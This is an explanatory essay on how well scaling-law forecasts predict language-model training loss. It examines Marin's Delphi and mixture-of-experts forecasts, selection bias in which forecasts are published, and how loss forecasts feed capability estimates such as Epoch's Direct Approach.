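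In 2024, Gadre and colleagues tested whether scaling laws still hold for models trained on far more tokens than is compute-optimal, a practice that makes models cheaper to run after training. They predicted the held-out losses of two models, one with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens and one with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 138 billion tokens. Both predictions had an extrapolation ratio of about 300 and came close to the measured losses. The team published the predictions and results together, so readers have to trust that the results did not influence the choice of formula. Both runs used less than 10^22 FLOPs, under one ten-thousandth of the compute of a 10^26 FLOP frontier run.

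### The Delphi forecast

Marin began at Stanford University in 2024 and is now part of the nonprofit Open Athena. In May 2026 it described Delphi, which was built to study scaling. According to Marin, Delphi consists of a recipe that turns a compute budget into a model configuration, a series of models that follow the recipe, and a scaling law that uses the smaller models to predict the larger ones.

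The recipe holds constant most of the factors that could distort the scaling curve. Every model has the same basic design, based on Alibaba's Qwen 3, and uses the same tokenizer and mixture of web text, code and mathematical documents. The learning rate rises during the first 10% of training, stays constant, then falls to zero over the last 20%. The optimizer, AdamH, keeps the overall size of each weight matrix at its starting value, which makes weight decay unnecessary and leaves developers one fewer setting to tune at each scale.

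The best learning rate also depends on the length of training. Delphi multiplies the learning rate by (T_0/T)^0.3, where T is the number of training tokens and T_0 is 2.5 billion. This factor is 0.74 for a run with 7 billion tokens and 0.19 for one with 628 billion.

Marin fitted the scaling law to runs between 3 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^20 FLOPs. At each budget it trained models of several sizes, some far from the optimum. One model at the top budget had 6.7 billion parameters but only 7 billion training tokens, about one token per parameter. Marin left its runs at 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 FLOPs out of the fit.

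The largest of these had 25 billion parameters and was trained on 628 billion tokens. Marin's preregistered forecast of the final loss was accurate to within 0.2%. The model's description does not specify whether this loss is for training or held-out text.

The target run used 10^23 FLOPs and the largest fitted run used 3 × 10^20, so the extrapolation ratio was 333. Marin describes this as a forecast made with 300 times less compute than the target, but that compares the target with a single small run. The money saved depends on the combined compute of all the small runs. Ten models at the top budget alone would use 3 × 10^21 FLOPs, only 33 times less than the target.

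### How much the Delphi result establishes

A forecast error of 0.2% is close to the smallest that noise allows. In the synthetic example, the loss at 10^23 FLOPs is 2.058 nats, so a 0.2% error is 0.004 nats, about one and a half times the seed noise used throughout. Even a forecaster who knew the curve exactly would often miss a single run's loss by 0.1%.

A forecast from only three runs would usually be less accurate. With runs at 3 × 10^18, 3 × 10^19 and 3 × 10^20 FLOPs, a forecast from Aitken's formula would have a standard deviation of 0.018 nats at 10^23 FLOPs, or 0.9% of the loss. It would fall within 0.2% of the actual loss about one time in six. Delphi's many runs at each budget should reduce that noise considerably, but we can't tell from one result how much of the accuracy was luck. Forecasts for several large runs would give a better estimate of the typical error.

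Even so, a result this accurate can rule out many wrong curves. The synthetic curves with floors of 1.75 and 1.85, which match the true losses at 10^19 and 10^21 FLOPs, miss the true loss by about 0.3% at 10^22 FLOPs and 0.7% at 10^23. For a curve of this kind to be accurate to 0.2% at 10^23, its floor would have to be within about 0.014 nats of the true one. A curve without a floor would give a loss 4% too low at 10^22 and 10% too low at 10^23.

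The same curves can be used to estimate the forecast error at 10^26 FLOPs after a successful test at 10^23. An error of 0.014 nats in the floor would move the forecast at 10^26 by about 0.009 nats, which is equivalent to halving or doubling the compute. The uncertainty from the small runs alone is much larger. But this estimate assumes a single power law throughout, and the test could not have detected a break between 10^23 and 10^26.

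Other researchers have used the Delphi models to study midtraining, a later stage in which a model trains on specially chosen text. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* fits a separate curve to held-out loss on mathematical text for each data mixture and learning rate. It uses base models trained with up to 3 × 10^20 FLOPs for the fits and compares the curves with results at 10^21 and 10^22 FLOPs. Readers can remove the largest runs from the fit and see the predictions get worse.

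### Marin's mixture-of-experts runs

Marin then applied the approach to a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active for each token. Training used 1 trillion tokens and about 10^23 FLOPs. The preregistered loss was 2.252 (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*). Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, reports that the run finished within 1% of it, which puts the final loss between 2.23 and 2.27.

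According to a summary of Liang's post by Backlist, a site that ranks social media posts, the run reached a lower loss than forecast. This is still a forecast error, because a forecaster who counted only disappointing runs as errors could get a perfect record by always predicting a high loss. On the synthetic curve, a loss 1% below the forecast at 10^23 FLOPs is what the curve predicts for a run with 65% more compute.

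The 1% margin is also large compared with the gains developers look for. Hall reports that the mixture-of-experts recipe is in theory 6.7 times as efficient as Delphi's, although the speedup on Marin's hardware was 3.6-fold. On the synthetic curve, a 6.7-fold increase in compute from 10^23 FLOPs lowers the loss by 3.4%, so a 1% error is nearly a third of that gain.

A second mixture-of-experts run, Snowball, also came within 1% of its target. Snowball has 67 billion parameters, 2 billion of them active, and was trained on 10 trillion tokens (Dial, 2026, *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*). That is about 5,000 tokens per active parameter, compared with about 60 for the 129-billion-parameter run. The two runs used similar amounts of compute, but Dial warns against comparing their losses because Snowball's training text contained more code, which is easier to predict.

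Marin's largest model has 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, and finished pretraining on 18 trillion tokens in November 2026. By the usual formula, training took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOPs, 25 times as many as the earlier runs. Before the run finished, Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a public forecast, based on runs 300 times smaller, of the model's loss on Paloma, a benchmark of held-out text from many sources. In early September, about two weeks after the launch, Hall wrote that the run was in line with predictions.

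This forecast tests the scaling law less cleanly than Delphi's did. Open Athena described it as a lower bound on performance because the team planned to improve the model during training. Dial's chart of the run marks a new data mixture, a further data phase and two increases in context length, from about 4,000 tokens to 16,000 and then 65,000. The Paloma losses remain comparable because the test text stays the same, but the target run no longer follows the recipe of the small runs. If the final loss is below the forecast, the improvements may have lowered it, or the original curve may have predicted too high a loss. The team could distinguish between these explanations by repeating some of the small runs with the final recipe.

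### Which forecasts become public

A list of published successes probably makes forecasting look more accurate than it is. Suppose forecast errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1%, and developers publish only the forecasts that come within 1%. About two thirds of the forecasts would appear, and their errors would have a standard deviation of 0.54%, which would make the method look almost twice as accurate as it is.

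Registering a forecast in advance prevents a developer from quietly dropping it or changing the formula afterwards, but the developer can still choose which runs to forecast. Dial writes that a public forecast is meaningful only if the team tunes it carefully and uses an architecture it trusts to scale predictably. Marin's record therefore describes forecasts for well-tested recipes. A developer who combines several new ideas in a large run should expect larger errors.

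Troubled runs may also leave no result that can test a forecast. Hall recalls that Marin's earlier 32-billion-parameter run, which began with largely untested hyperparameters, had sudden jumps in loss. The team had to change the architecture partway through and move to other hardware. After such changes, the final loss no longer tests a forecast for the original recipe. The run is therefore missing from the evidence, even though developers need to know about the risk of such problems.

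Leading AI companies publish too little about their large training runs for outsiders to check forecasts against them. OpenAI's GPT-4 report omitted the model's size, training compute and data. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) has to guess how AI companies measure progress in their training methods, and asks them to publish the data.

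Davidson discusses improvements whose benefit grows with scale. In an invented example, a new architecture helps as much as multiplying compute by 1.1 at 10^20 FLOPs and by 4 at 10^25. On the synthetic curve, a developer who assumed that the multiplier stayed at 1.1 would forecast a loss at 10^25 that was only 1.2% too high. The forecast would look fairly good but would miss most of a major improvement's value.

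Published losses may not be enough for an outsider to check a forecast. Magic's four models have losses on private code of 0.246, 0.222, 0.202 and 0.194 bits per byte, at budgets labeled 10^21 to 10^24 FLOPs. Aitken's formula applied to the first three gives 0.185 for the fourth, which is 4.5% too low. But the labels appear to be rounded. Magic matched a DeepSeek model with a loss of 0.202 using about half of GPT-3's training compute, or roughly 1.6 × 10^23 FLOPs. If that was the third model, the runs are not evenly spaced and the formula does not apply. Without exact compute figures, an outsider cannot tell whether the forecast missed because the runs were unevenly spaced or because the curve is flattening.

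### From loss to abilities

Some forecasts of AI capabilities start from a forecast of loss, so errors in the loss forecast carry over to them. One example is Epoch AI's Direct Approach, which Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu published in 2023. It estimates the compute needed to train a model whose writing a judge cannot distinguish from a human expert's. A model that could write a research paper to this standard should also be able to do the thinking it requires. Barnett and Besiroglu treat the estimate as an upper bound, because a model may do a task well without imitating a person so closely.

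The link to loss comes from imagining an ideal judge who knows the probability that both the human and the model would give to every token. Each token of human text provides evidence of ln(p_human/p_model) that a human wrote it. On average, this equals the model's loss minus the entropy of the text, which is the loss of a perfect predictor. If the fitted floor E equals the entropy, the evidence per token is the reducible loss. Moving the judge from even odds to 99 to 1 takes ln 99, or 4.6 nats, so

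tokens needed ≈ 4.6/(L − E)

At 10^26 FLOPs, the synthetic model has 0.082 nats of reducible loss, and the ideal judge would need about 56 tokens. Human judges use the evidence less efficiently, so the Direct Approach multiplies this token count by a slowdown factor. With an illustrative factor of 50 and a task of 10,000 tokens, the reducible loss would have to fall to 0.023 nats, which takes 2 × 10^29 FLOPs on the synthetic curve.

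Converting loss into compute greatly magnifies any error. With an exponent of one sixth, halving the reducible loss takes 64 times the compute. Two of the published fits to the Chinchilla runs, with loss floors of 1.817 and 1.905, give compute requirements of 3 × 10^28 and 2 × 10^27 FLOPs for the same task and judge, a factor of about 15 apart.

A large test run could distinguish those two fits, because their predictions differ by almost 2% at 10^23 FLOPs, but it could not establish that the floor equals the entropy of the text. Suppose the synthetic curve is exactly right, with its floor at 1.80 nats, but the entropy is 1.78 nats because this kind of model has 0.02 nats of error that scaling cannot remove. Every loss forecast would still be exact, but coming within 0.023 nats of the entropy would take about 4 × 10^34 FLOPs, roughly 200,000 times the original estimate.

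Delphi's benchmark forecasts avoid this problem because they do not require the entropy of text. Marin first predicts a continuous measure for each benchmark, such as the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer. It then converts this measure into a score with an S-shaped curve fitted to other developers' models. The small runs can't be used to fit this curve because, below about 10^21 FLOPs, most scores stay near chance even as the underlying probabilities improve steadily. An error in the predicted measure affects the score most where the curve is steep. The method also assumes that the new model turns better predictions into correct answers at the same rate as the models used to fit the curve, which a loss forecast cannot test.
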